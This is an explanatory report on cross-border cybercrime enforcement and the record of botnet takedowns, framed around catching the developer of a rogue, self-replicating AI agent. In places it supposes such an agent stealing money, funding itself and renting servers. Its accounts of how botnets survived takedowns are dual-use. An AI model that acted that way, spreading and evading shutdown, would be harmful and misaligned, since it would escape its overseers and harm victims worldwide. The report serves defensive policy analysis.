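A rogue developer whose agent caused a disaster would attract the kind of investigation that followed WannaCry, so the table of famous cases is a better guide to the developer's chances of being identified than the 0.05% figure. The rates for ordinary cybercrime are more relevant while the damage is small and scattered. If the agent emptied a few accounts in each of several countries, the thefts could look unrelated, and police might not realise for months that they were looking for the developer of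 an AI agent.

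## What can be done when the author lives in an uncooperative country?

Police can rarely arrest a suspect whose government refuses to help. They can wait for the suspect to travel, and meanwhile seize any money and servers they can reach. Evgeniy Bogachev, whom US prosecutors charged in 2014 with running the Gameover Zeus botnet, has never stood trial. Even friendly governments often take months to send evidence across a border that a replicator could cross in minutes.

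### How evidence and suspects cross borders

Suppose a replicator breaks into a bank in Ohio, and the FBI traces it to a server rented from a hosting company in Germany. The FBI has no power to search that server, and the company may delete its login records within weeks.

The FBI's first step is a preservation request. Each member of the Budapest Convention, the 2001 cybercrime treaty, runs a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests. Germany can order the company to keep the records for at least 60 days while the United States prepares a formal request. The order only prevents deletion, so the FBI still can't read the records.

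To get a customer's records from a company that rents out servers in Germany, American investigators need mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to use its legal powers to collect evidence. The US Justice Department sets out the facts, the suspected offence and the records it wants. German officials check the request against German law and get a court order if they need one. The company gives the records to the German authorities, who send them to the United States. If the records show that the customer connected through another rented server in Brazil, the Americans have to make a new request to Brazil.

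In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention found that replies to one country's requests to another for evidence normally took between six and 24 months. A review group that advised President Obama reported in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Governments have since created some shortcuts, but these don't help with a hosting company in Russia. A treaty between Britain and the United States lets British police send orders directly to American companies. EU rules that began to apply in August 2026 give service providers ten days to hand over data, or eight hours in an emergency.

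Governments can often refuse assistance, and can almost always refuse extradition, if the act is not a crime in both countries, a requirement called dual criminality. The two offences can have different names, but both must cover what the suspect did. The requirement was an obstacle to extraditing Onel de Guzman, the author of ILOVEYOU, because the Philippines had no matching offence. It could also protect a rogue developer. If a man in Ohio built a replicator to rob British banks, his work might be a crime in Britain before it was one in the United States, so an American court might refuse to extradite him.

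If the United States wants to extradite a suspect from England, it sends a request to the Home Secretary. A judge then decides whether the offence qualifies and whether extradition would violate the suspect's human rights, and the suspect can appeal. Gary McKinnon, a British man whom US prosecutors accused of hacking military computers, resisted extradition for about seven years before the Home Secretary blocked it in 2012 because of the risk that he would kill himself.

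Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. Germany also refuses to extradite its own citizens, except to EU countries and international courts. But Germany prosecutes its hackers at home, as it did with the author of Sasser, whereas Russia seldom prosecutes hackers who attack only foreigners.

### Two cybercrime treaties

The Budapest Convention has about 80 members, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but neither Russia nor China. Russia objected especially to Article 32, which lets police in one member country read data stored in another without asking the second country's government, if someone with legal authority over the data agrees. Russia campaigned for a UN treaty instead.

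The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. According to the United Nations, 71 states and the EU signed it at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed by December 4, 2026, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam.

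| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 2001 | October 2025 |
| In force | Since 2004 | No |
| Ratifications | About 80 | 3 |
| United States | Member | Has not signed |
| Russia and China | Not members | Both have signed |
| Crimes for which states share electronic evidence | Any crime | The treaty's own offences, and any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
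| Contact points open at all hours | Yes | Yes |

One of the main objections comes from the four-year rule. Some governments punish criticism of the state with more than four years in prison, and opponents fear that these governments will use the treaty to obtain evidence about dissidents abroad. The Budapest Convention covers even more crimes, but most of its members are democracies, and it requires them to have safeguards for human rights. The UN treaty lets a state refuse a request that it believes is political, but leaves many details of the safeguards to national law. When The Record asked why the US had not signed in Hanoi, the State Department said only that it "continues to review the treaty".

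Governments are already arguing about what to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe Chinese and Russian proposals for a protocol that would create many new offences. China's would cover deliberately spreading false information with AI, and Russia's would cover the criminal use of AI, along with extremism and offences involving "historical content". The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand first want evidence of a gap in existing law. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the treaty's wording isn't tied to particular technologies, so it can already apply to a break-in by an AI agent. States have also failed to agree on how far independent organisations may take part in the treaty's meetings.

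A country that made releasing dangerous AI a crime, with a maximum sentence of four years or more, could request evidence under the UN treaty once the treaty is in force. The other state could still refuse because the release isn't a crime under its own law or because helping would harm its security. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) reports that the treaty will go to Russia's parliament for ratification, with reservations, by the end of 2026. Ratification wouldn't oblige Russia to hand over Bogachev.

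### Bogachev and Gameover Zeus

In June 2014 the FBI and police from 11 other countries, including Ukraine but not Russia, took control of Gameover Zeus from its operators. The botnet had infected 500,000 to one million computers, and the FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses. The Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* announced a 14-count indictment against Bogachev, then 30 and living in Anapa on Russia's Black Sea coast. Prosecutors also alleged he was an administrator of Cryptolocker, ransomware that had infected more than 234,000 computers.

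In 2015 the State Department offered $3 million for information leading to Bogachev's arrest. Announcing the reward, the assistant attorney general said that the criminals no longer controlled the botnet but Bogachev remained at large, according to the Justice Department. In 2017 The New York Times' *Russian Espionage Piggybacks on a Cybercriminal’s Hacking* reported that the FBI was tracking his movements, hoping to catch him if he left Russia.

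Russia may have had a reason to protect Bogachev. Engadget's *Russia used a cybercriminal's botnet for a spying campaign* (2017) summarised the newspaper's finding that Russian intelligence used the botnet for spying between 2011 and 2014. Infected computers received orders to search for documents on subjects such as US support for Syrian rebels. This does not prove that he was a willing partner, but a botnet with access to hundreds of thousands of foreign computers is useful to an intelligence service.

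The fate of Bogachev's alleged associates has depended heavily on where they went. *Criminal Complaint* (2019), by the FBI agent Jacob Foiles, lists seven alleged members of an earlier gang, the Jabber Zeus Crew, three of them living in Russia and four in Ukraine. Swiss police arrested one of the Ukrainians, Vyacheslav Penchukov, in Geneva in 2022, and an American court sentenced him to nine years in prison. Italy later handed over the alleged programmer "MrICQ". None of the three in Russia, who include Bogachev, has appeared in an American court.

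### Evil Corp and the Russian state

Maksim Yakubets, another of the three, was the gang's link to money mules, people who receive stolen money and wire it abroad. US prosecutors had charged him in an earlier case, but only under his nickname, "aqua". Foiles estimated that the gang tried to steal about $220 million and got about $70 million.

In 2014 Yakubets and several associates created Dridex, malware that stole bank logins, and formed the group Evil Corp. The National Crime Agency's *Evil Corp* (2024) describes a family business in Moscow that employed Yakubets's father, brother and cousins and extorted at least $300 million from victims worldwide. The agency says that before 2019 Russian intelligence services also assigned the group cyberattacks and spying against NATO members. Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic intelligence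 agency, helped arrange the group's relationships with these services.

In December 2019 the US government imposed sanctions on the group, charged Yakubets and another member, and offered up to $5 million for information leading to Yakubets's capture or conviction. Sanctions freeze the target's assets in the country that imposes them and forbid that country's citizens and companies to deal with the target. An FBI official said that Russia had been "helpful to a point" in the investigation (The Moscow Times, *US Cracks Down on Russian Cybercrime Group Evil Corp*). The National Crime Agency reported that, after the sanctions and charges, Benderskiy provided senior members with security and used his influence to make sure that the Russian authorities left them alone.

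The sanctions still hurt the group. American victims could no longer legally pay it, so it stopped using Dridex and disguised its ransomware under a series of new names. Members abandoned online accounts, restricted their movements and became suspicious of each other. But one attack with the renamed software brought in $40 million, the largest known ransom at the time, and Yakubets's deputy, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, later used LockBit's ransomware. The National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) named Ryzhenkov in October 2024, when Britain, the United States and Australia announced further sanctions.

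The agency concludes that Evil Corp's success and influence have dwindled since 2019. It helped plan the action it is assessing, so it has a reason to judge it generously. But the group's repeated changes of software suggest that it was under pressure. Members were still free in Russia, and one came third with his company in a programming contest that the Wagner mercenary group organised in December 2022.

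### REvil and the brief cooperation with Russia

The ransomware group REvil earned more than $120 million in 2020, according to an IBM estimate cited by Krebs on Security (2022). In July 2021 it used software from the American company Kaseya to attack more than a thousand businesses. President Biden called President Putin and urged him to act, and the two governments set up a working group on cybercrime.

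On January 14, 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, raided homes and detained 14 suspected members of the REvil ransomware group. It seized 426 million roubles, $600,000, €500,000 and 20 expensive cars. A US official confirmed that the suspects included the person responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which had caused fuel shortages in the United States, according to Axios' *U.S. confirms Russia arrested REvil ransomware hackers* (2022). The arrests came as Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border. The official denied any connection, but some analysts suspected that Moscow was showing what it could offer if Washington avoided a confrontation.

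Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks later, and the working group stopped meeting. By May the case had shrunk to thefts from "two Mexicans living in the United States", according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports* (2022). One defence lawyer suggested that the suspects should go free and help the Russian security services against Ukrainian hackers.

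Each government blamed the other. A senior Russian security official told the newspaper Kommersant that the White House had ended the cooperation unilaterally, according to TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia’s Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. Other Russian officials complained that the Americans had not sent the evidence they needed. The Moscow analyst Oleg Shakirov told CyberScoop that investigators would naturally need information from victims abroad, though the complaint might look like an excuse. Much of the evidence about Kaseya was indeed in the United States. But the FSB had the suspects and had searched their homes, so it could have learned a great deal by itself if the case had still been a priority.

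Russian courts convicted eight of the 14. Four received sentences of up to six and a half years in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025 but were released because they had already spent enough time in custody, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). Those four were convicted of trading stolen card data and using malware for card fraud, in a case that didn't cover the ransomware attacks.

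By contrast, Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who had carried out the Kaseya attack with REvil's software, when he crossed their border in October 2021. Poland extradited him to the United States within five months, and a court there later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison.

### Substitutes for extradition

Arresting suspects when they travel abroad is the only substitute for their home country's cooperation that regularly puts them in prison. Police in Rome arrested Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who helped ransomware groups get into American companies, and Italy extradited him. He was sentenced to 81 months, according to the Justice Department's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking U.S. Companies*. Swiss police detained Vladislav Klyushin, the owner of a Moscow technology company, at the request of the United States when he went to Switzerland to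 ski in 2021. He was charged with trading shares using stolen earnings reports, according to emptywheel's *Behind the Arrest of Putin's Pen Tester* (2021). A court in Boston sentenced him to nine years.

Klyushin served less than half of his sentence. On August 1, 2024, the United States returned him and Roman Seleznev, a hacker serving 27 years for stealing card data, to Russia in the largest East–West prisoner exchange since the Cold War. Russia and Belarus released 16 people, including the American journalist Evan Gershkovich. Seleznev had been in custody for ten years and Klyushin for more than three, so the arrests still kept both men from their work for a long time. But such exchanges can weaken deterrence, because a hacker whom the Russian state values may expect it to bargain for his return. They also give governments a reason to imprison foreigners.

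Publicly naming a suspect makes it less likely that he will be arrested while travelling. If prosecutors keep the charges secret, he may take a holiday in a country that will extradite him. Announcing the charges warns banks and potential partners to avoid him, but it also warns him to stay at home. Prosecutors generally have more reason to announce charges once they think the suspect is unlikely to travel.

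The rewards for Bogachev, Yakubets and LockBit's alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, have not led to an arrest. A tip was enough to get Sasser's author arrested because he lived within reach of German police. An informant in Moscow could tell the FBI exactly where Yakubets lives without getting him arrested, and the informant might go to prison for treason.

Governments can seize a suspect's money even when they can't arrest the suspect. In November 2021 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized $6.1 million linked to Yevgeniy Polyanin, a Russian it accused of using REvil's ransomware. This works best when an exchange or bank in a friendly country holds the money. If an AI agent funds itself, seizing its money might also leave it unable to pay for servers.

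Intelligence agencies can act without the other state's consent. In 2021 the United States and a foreign partner secretly broke into REvil's servers, and the group went offline in October, three months before Russia raided it. Such operations can be quick, but they may reveal secret methods and leave the criminals free to rebuild.

China's Integrity Technology Group, a state contractor, has withstood both seizures and sanctions. In September 2024 the FBI took control of a botnet that the company ran, and in January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on it. On October 8, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of internet domains used by two more of its tools. Microscan searched networks for weaknesses, and FishHub supported phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get into a victim's network. Microscan's targets included a power company in South Carolina and airports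 in Japan and Poland, according to *DOJ, FBI seize Flax Typhoon-linked hacking tools Microscan, FishHub* (Starks, 2026).

The company has contracts with the Chinese government, which has not acted against it. CircleID's *US Seizes Seven Domains Linked to Alleged Chinese Cyber Espionage Operation* notes that it is unclear whether the tools will return to operation after the seizure. A domain is only an address, so the company can register another one if it still has the software. American officials made the company's work harder and warned its targets, but two years of takedowns and sanctions did not shut it down.

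### Would a state shelter a developer whose AI endangered it too?

Bogachev and Evil Corp mostly harmed foreigners, so Russia lost little by protecting them. Russia might be less willing to protect the developer of a replicator that spread without regard to borders. In most of the rare publicly reported cases of Russian authorities arresting hackers, the suspects had stolen from or targeted Russian citizens, according to DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024). To avoid arrest, many ransomware developers, including REvil, make their programs shut down on computers that use Russian. A rogue developer who couldn't make an AI agent avoid Russian targets as reliably would lose that protection.

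Rival states have also cooperated against dangers they both recognised. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and destroy Russian nuclear weapons. Zero Day's *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals* describes a 1994 agreement under which the FBI and Russian police worked together on investigations. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

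But shared harm has not reliably led to cooperation over malware. WannaCry infected about 1,000 computers at Russia's interior ministry in May 2017. Putin blamed American intelligence, which had developed the attack tool the worm's makers reused. A month later, the NotPetya worm damaged companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. Despite the damage at home, Russia did not prosecute anyone.

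A government might also disbelieve the warning. If the United States told China that a Chinese laboratory was about to release a catastrophic system, Chinese officials could suspect an attempt to hold back a competitor. The Americans might have to reveal an informant or a secret method to convince them. Experts disagree about which systems are dangerous, so Chinese officials could find a respected scientist to tell them the risk was exaggerated.

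The developer may also be useful to the government. In its case over the theft of data from 500 million Yahoo accounts, the Justice Department alleged that FSB officers used the wanted hacker Alexsey Belan instead of arresting him. Defense One (2026) reports that China relies heavily on private companies for hacking, which makes responsibility easier to deny. A government that wanted a powerful AI agent for spying could use the agent's developer in the same way, and might overestimate its ability to control the agent.

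A country's leadership also doesn't necessarily decide who gets protection. Benderskiy's influence helped keep Evil Corp safe, and a Russian court imprisoned an FSB officer in 2024 for taking bribes from cybercriminals. A developer with a well-connected relative or enough money might be safe for months before senior officials considered the danger.

Shared interest is therefore more likely to lead a state to shut down a dangerous system than to surrender the developer. Even a hostile government would probably try to stop a replicator that was disrupting its own country's hospitals or banks, and might quietly arrest or recruit the developer. Before that point, rivalry and doubt would probably outweigh the shared interest. If the system had already spread abroad, foreign defenders would also need the developer's records and source code, which a suspicious government might keep for itself.

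## How are botnets taken down, and does it last?

Police and companies can cut a botnet's operator off from hundreds of thousands of infected computers in a single day, even if the operator is safe in Russia. But the disruption often doesn't last. Emotet, TrickBot, Qakbot and LockBit, four of the biggest criminal services that police or companies have disrupted since 2020, all came back, though most were weaker. Whether a takedown succeeds depends on whether the aim is to eliminate the service, reduce the harm it does or make it more expensive to run.

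### The steps of a takedown

Investigators first have to work out how the infected computers receive their orders. They run samples of the malware on an isolated machine, record the internet addresses it contacts, then block those addresses and see which others it contacts. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) automated this test. The software ran each sample once undisturbed, twice with its domain names made to look deleted, and twice with its connections cut. One run in each pair lasted twice as long as the other. If the longer run produced many more addresses, the malware was probably generating new domain names or looking for other infected machines, in which case seizing a fixed list of domains would not stop it.

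They also searched old records of DNS, the internet's directory, which translates domain names into the numerical addresses of machines. Criminals change domains often because domains are cheap, but they tend to keep their servers for longer, so one known domain can lead investigators to others that have pointed to the same server. Investigators can also write an emulator, a program that poses as an infected computer. Proofpoint and IBM built one to track the password-stealing malware StealC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*.

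Next, the investigators need legal authority. Police apply for warrants, while a company such as Microsoft sues the unknown operators and asks a judge to order domain registrars to hand over the domains. Courts often keep these orders secret until the day of the operation, because an operator who was warned could direct the infected computers to a new server. For the same reason, everyone involved tries to take down all the servers at once.

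The harmless server that receives the redirected connections is called a sinkhole. Non-profit groups such as the Shadowserver Foundation pass the infected computers' addresses to internet providers, which can warn the owners. After police acted against StealC in June 2026, the foundation published its *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* for this purpose.

Sometimes police also remove the malware remotely. In January 2021 police took over Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware, and sent its infected computers an update that deleted Emotet that April. In August 2023 the FBI redirected the traffic of Qakbot, a similar botnet of about 700,000 computers, to FBI servers, which sent the computers an uninstaller. According to the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), American authorities got a court's permission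 to remove the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers in November 2026.

Remote removal is controversial because police run software on computers whose owners haven't agreed to it. It can also leave a lot of malware behind. The Qakbot uninstaller did not remove any other malware that criminals had already installed through the botnet.

### Kelihos and control without a central server

A botnet with one command server is easy to run, but seizing that server cuts the operator off from the infected computers. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected computer keeps a list of others and exchanges orders and updated lists with them, so seizing one machine achieves little. Defenders instead have to get their own server's address into the lists until the infected computers connect only to that server.

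Kelihos sent about four billion spam messages a day until Microsoft obtained a court order against its domains in September 2011. Nadji and colleagues found that successful lookups of those domains stopped on the day of the takedown. But new versions of Kelihos soon appeared. The researchers examined 168 samples from before the takedown and found that the malware could also communicate peer-to-peer, which they suggested may have helped it come back.

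The operator of Kelihos could also have built a new botnet. Kaspersky, a security company that worked with Microsoft, had attacked the first one's peer-to-peer network too, and the later versions used altered code. Security companies took over a second version in March 2012, and a third followed. Kelihos stopped for good only in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested its Russian operator, Peter Levashov, while he was on holiday in Barcelona, and the FBI took control of the network.

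Nadji and colleagues examined 45 active botnets in April 2013 and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them by acting against domain names alone. Of the 45, 25 had no backup, 17 had a fixed list of spare domains, two could generate new domain names, and one had a peer-to-peer backup. The researchers didn't test their conclusion by trying to disable the botnets, and they didn't predict whether the operators would have started again with new malware.

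### Conficker: infections without an operator

The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards. Its later versions generated 50,000 new domain names every day and checked a sample of them for instructions, so the operator could regain control of some machines by registering a few of the names. Researchers reverse-engineered the worm so they could predict the names. A coalition of companies and registries, the Conficker Working Group, registered or blocked them before the operator could use them.

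The group largely succeeded, but the worm stayed on the computers. In 2015 Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten analysed six years of sinkhole records and found that nearly a million machines were still infected, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet. National centres that helped people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Vu and colleagues note in their study of takedowns that many routers were still compromised two years after the FBI disrupted the VPNFilter botnet.

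These leftover infections are a risk as long as the malware keeps checking for commands. If the defenders stop paying for a sinkhole's domains, someone else may be able to register them and take over the infected machines that still connect to them.

### What takedowns miss

Nadji and colleagues also checked how thorough three of Microsoft's takedowns had been. They counted lookups of each domain as a rough measure of how many infected computers were using it, and then calculated:

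improvement ratio = median daily lookups of the domains their method found ÷ median daily lookups of the domains in the takedown

A ratio above 1 suggests that the takedown missed active domains. For domains with links to known malware, the ratio was 0.9 for Kelihos and 1.0 for a botnet built with the Zeus malware, so those two takedowns look fairly complete. The ratio was almost 14 for the 2012 operation against 3322.org, a provider of free web addresses that the Nitol botnet used. Microsoft had taken over the directory service for all of 3322.org, redirected the addresses it considered malicious and kept the rest working. As a result, Microsoft was also providing reliable service to many addresses that were probably malicious.

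The ratios are higher, between 4 and 19, if the list includes every domain with a bad reputation score. But nobody had a complete list of the real command domains to check this against, and reputation scores can be wrong. Seizing every suspicious domain would also harm innocent people. In 2014 Microsoft took over domains belonging to another address provider, No-IP, and cut off many of its legitimate customers for several days.

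Defenders can also interfere with each other. During the Zeus takedown, Microsoft appears to have taken over domains that another organisation had already directed to its own sinkhole. Botnet operators can also recover some of their domains, as Mariposa's operators did by bribing a registrar.

### How three malware operations responded

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three malware operations for a year to see what happened after police acted against them. The security company Symantec supplied records of 81.5 million downloads by 12 million customers who had agreed to share data. The records covered one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. The researchers used several antivirus programs to help identify the malicious files, then counted how often each kind of malware appeared and how many servers and domains it came from.

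Dridex, Evil Corp's bank-fraud malware, grew during a two-month sinkhole operation and kept growing until the end of February 2016. Ife and colleagues suggest that police may have sinkholed the command servers but not the separate servers that delivered the malware to new victims. The operators also had plenty of warning, since police had arrested one of them in August and British police had tried a sinkhole in September. They may have expanded on purpose to make up for the computers they expected to lose.

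The Dorkbot worm declined sharply after police seized servers and set up a sinkhole in December 2015, but soon recovered. Its activity was so erratic before the operation that even the brief drop may have been a coincidence. About three weeks before the operation, Dorkbot had switched its main source of downloads from a German web address to a server in Poland. The source later moved to France, briefly to the Netherlands and then back to France. Ife and colleagues suggest that these moves may have helped Dorkbot survive the takedown.

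Upatre was a program that installed other malware, mainly the bank-fraud malware Dyre. Russian police arrested suspected Dyre operators in Moscow in November 2015, and Upatre's downloads fell for several weeks. In April 2016, Upatre's operators switched from ordinary email services to large numbers of computer-generated Russian domains, 139 of which turned up on a single day. Dyre disappeared, but TrickBot, which many researchers consider its successor, appeared later that year.

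The study has no comparison group of malware that police left alone, so it can't show how much of the change the police caused. The evidence is weakest for Dridex, because the records include only two days before the sinkhole operation began. But the study shows that operators can keep infecting computers while police control part of their network.

Ife and colleagues also cite an earlier study of spam, which found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks but that seizing equipment worked for longer. Dorkbot, however, recovered quickly even though police had seized its servers.

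### The booter takedowns

The best evidence on whether takedowns reduce attacks comes from booters, websites that charge a few dollars to flood a target with internet traffic, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. On May 5, 2023, the authorities seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in the first round.

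Vu and colleagues had been visiting and testing booters every Monday, and had helped police choose the targets. After the seizures, the domains led to a page the researchers ran, which recorded 20.7 million requests. The researchers also used outside estimates of traffic to the booters' old and new websites, and read the booters' Telegram channels to learn when the booters returned.

In the first round, 25 of the 48 booters (52%) came back, half of them within 19 hours. The other 23 didn't return, and two of their operators offered their domains and code for sale or looked for freelance work. In the second round, all 11 came back, after a median of 42 hours. Most of the second round's targets had already shown they were determined to stay in business, so the higher return rate doesn't necessarily mean that the round was badly run.

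Most of the returning booters in the first round used nearly the same name with a different ending, such as .net instead of .com. Even so, the new sites had 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones.

The researchers used four sets of records to measure the effect on attacks. Two came from Hopscotch and AmpPot, networks of decoy machines that imitate the badly configured servers booters exploit to amplify their traffic. The third was a set of customer alerts from Netscout, a company that defends networks. The fourth came from the booters, most of which display a running total of attacks to impress customers.

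The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the weekly totals. It estimated how many attacks to expect from the long-term trend and the time of year, and how far the actual number differed from this after each round. A coefficient of b means that the number of attacks was e^b times the expected number. For Hopscotch, b was −0.499, so the number of attacks was e^−0.499 = 0.61 times the expected number, or 39% below it.

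| Source | Attacks per week before and after the first round | Simple fall | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout (the type of attack booters favour) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% |

Vu and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 20–40% in attacks worldwide. All four falls were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. For Hopscotch, the plausible range is 3% to 62%. The effect lasted about six weeks at most, and attacks then returned to or exceeded their earlier level. The second round had no significant effect in any of the four sets.

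Attacks often decline around Christmas, so the police may not have caused all of the fall. Two of the four sets also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers therefore call their figures an upper bound. They also chose the length of the effect partly by looking at the data, which makes a significant result easier to find.

Booters' customers could still buy attacks from other services. Two services that together claimed more than half of all attacks survived both rounds of takedowns, and the recovery came mostly from smaller, newer booters.

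### Emotet, TrickBot, Qakbot and LockBit

Each of these four operations was much larger than a booter, and each recovered differently.

| Target | Takedown | Time to return | Strength on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | January 2021 | 10 months | About 130,000 infected computers by March 2022, compared with 1.6 million before |
| TrickBot | October 2020 | Days; never completely offline | Among the most common malware again by mid-2021 |
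| Qakbot | August 2023 | 3½ months | Small email campaigns, after a botnet of about 700,000 computers |
| LockBit | February 2024 | 5 days | 69 active affiliates by May 2024, compared with 194 before |

Emotet probably stayed offline longest because police seized its main servers in several countries at once and then deleted the malware from victims' computers. Its operators had to start again, using TrickBot to install Emotet on computers that TrickBot had already infected.

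TrickBot had survived a takedown a year earlier. Microsoft obtained a court order against its servers, and US Cyber Command, part of the American military, reportedly sent the infected computers false instructions. Microsoft said it had disabled 94% of the essential servers within about a week, including nearly all of the replacements. But the operators kept enough of the network to rebuild, and abandoned it only in early 2022, when many of them were working for the Conti ransomware group.

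LockBit put up a new website less than a week after its takedown, but the National Crime Agency reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% by May 2024. The agency was assessing its own operation, and LockBit padded its new site with old or invented victims, so its true level of activity is uncertain. LockBit was still releasing new versions of its ransomware in late 2025, more than a year after police named its alleged leader.

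### Operation Endgame

Emotet's return showed the weakness of attacking one botnet at a time. Since May 2024, European and American police have been trying to hit many linked services together in Operation Endgame, the continuing campaign that included the June 2026 action against Amadey and StealC. It concentrates on malware that gives other criminals their first access to a victim's computer. Its main rounds against malware have been:

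| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Smokeloader, Bumblebee and others | Over 100 | Over 2,000 |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Qakbot, DanaBot and others | About 300 | 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 |

The first round led to four arrests in Armenia and Ukraine, according to DW's *Europol hits malware network in major cybercrime operation* (2024). The May 2025 round targeted new malware and successor groups that had emerged after the 2024 takedowns, according to Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*. It also targeted Bumblebee, which had been a target in the first round, and Qakbot, which the FBI had uninstalled less than two years earlier.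 Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports that the authorities also obtained international arrest warrants against 20 people.

The operator of Smokeloader sold access to infected computers and kept his customers' details in a database. Police seized the database in the first round and, before the next round, used it to trace customers, five of whom they detained or questioned.

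In the June 2026 round, police and their partners cleaned 14,971 hacked websites that spread SocGholish, which Operation Endgame links to Evil Corp. The sites told visitors to install a fake browser update. Many belonged to ordinary businesses such as restaurants and garages. The clean-up protected future visitors, but the site owners still had to change their passwords, because criminals who had the old ones could break in again.

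In November 2026 police used a similar approach against Gootloader, malware that spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites. The criminals pushed these sites up the search results, according to the Dutch police announcement *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026). Police cleaned 681 sites, and Politie reports that investigators also took action against the main suspect. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and the US Department of Justice connects it to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million.

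Authorities targeted StealC in both June and November because somebody rebuilt its network in between. Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, reports that German investigators traced the new servers to Virtualine, a "bulletproof" hosting company (one that ignores complaints about its customers). The FBI had seized Virtualine in October.

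The reports differ on whether police removed the StealC servers in a single week. Martin says police dismantled more than 100 servers that week, and Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, puts the figure at 102. But Politie says it had been watching for new StealC servers since June and that the total had reached 102, of which Dutch police had removed 80. The figure may therefore include servers that police took offline one by one over the summer and autumn.

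StealC's business model helps explain its quick return. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes the June targets as malware that its makers offered to other criminals as a service. Seizing the servers didn't remove the source code, and the customers still wanted to steal passwords.

It is hard to tell how much smaller the rebuilt network was. In June police found more than 24 million stolen logins from 384,000 computers infected with Amadey or StealC, according to Politie's *Operation Endgame*. In November they found 6.4 million logins from more than 40,000 victims. These counts are hard to compare because the logins came from different combinations of malware and may have taken different lengths of time to collect.

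### Three ways to judge success

Takedowns have a poor record if success means that the service disappears. Nearly half of the booters in the first round disappeared, but none in the second did, and neither did Emotet, TrickBot, Qakbot or LockBit. Kelihos disappeared only after six years, when police arrested the operator.

Takedowns look more successful if the aim is to reduce harm, even temporarily. If police caused the entire fall in attacks in the Hopscotch records and it lasted the full six weeks, they prevented about 120,000 attacks in that dataset alone. Emotet's absence spared many potential victims for ten months, although some of its customers must have bought access to computers from other criminals.

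A third aim is to make crime less profitable. By this measure, even the second round of booter takedowns had some success. Attacks didn't fall, but the returning sites attracted very few visitors, so their operators had rebuilt them for much less business. LockBit likewise got its website back within days but lost most of its affiliates. But rebuilding gets easier with practice. After registering a new domain, booter operators typically needed eight hours to get a site running in the first round and two hours in the second. Police need months of investigation and paperwork for each round, so operators may be able to keep this up longer than police can.

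Defenders reply that repeated takedowns do more damage than the time offline suggests, because criminals stop trusting each other. A customer who rents malware has to believe that the service will still exist next month and that police aren't reading its records. The Smokeloader arrests gave customers reason to doubt this. Britain's National Crime Agency ran fake booters that collected the details of people who tried to sign up. LockBit promised to delete victims' data if they paid, but police found data on its servers from victims who had paid.

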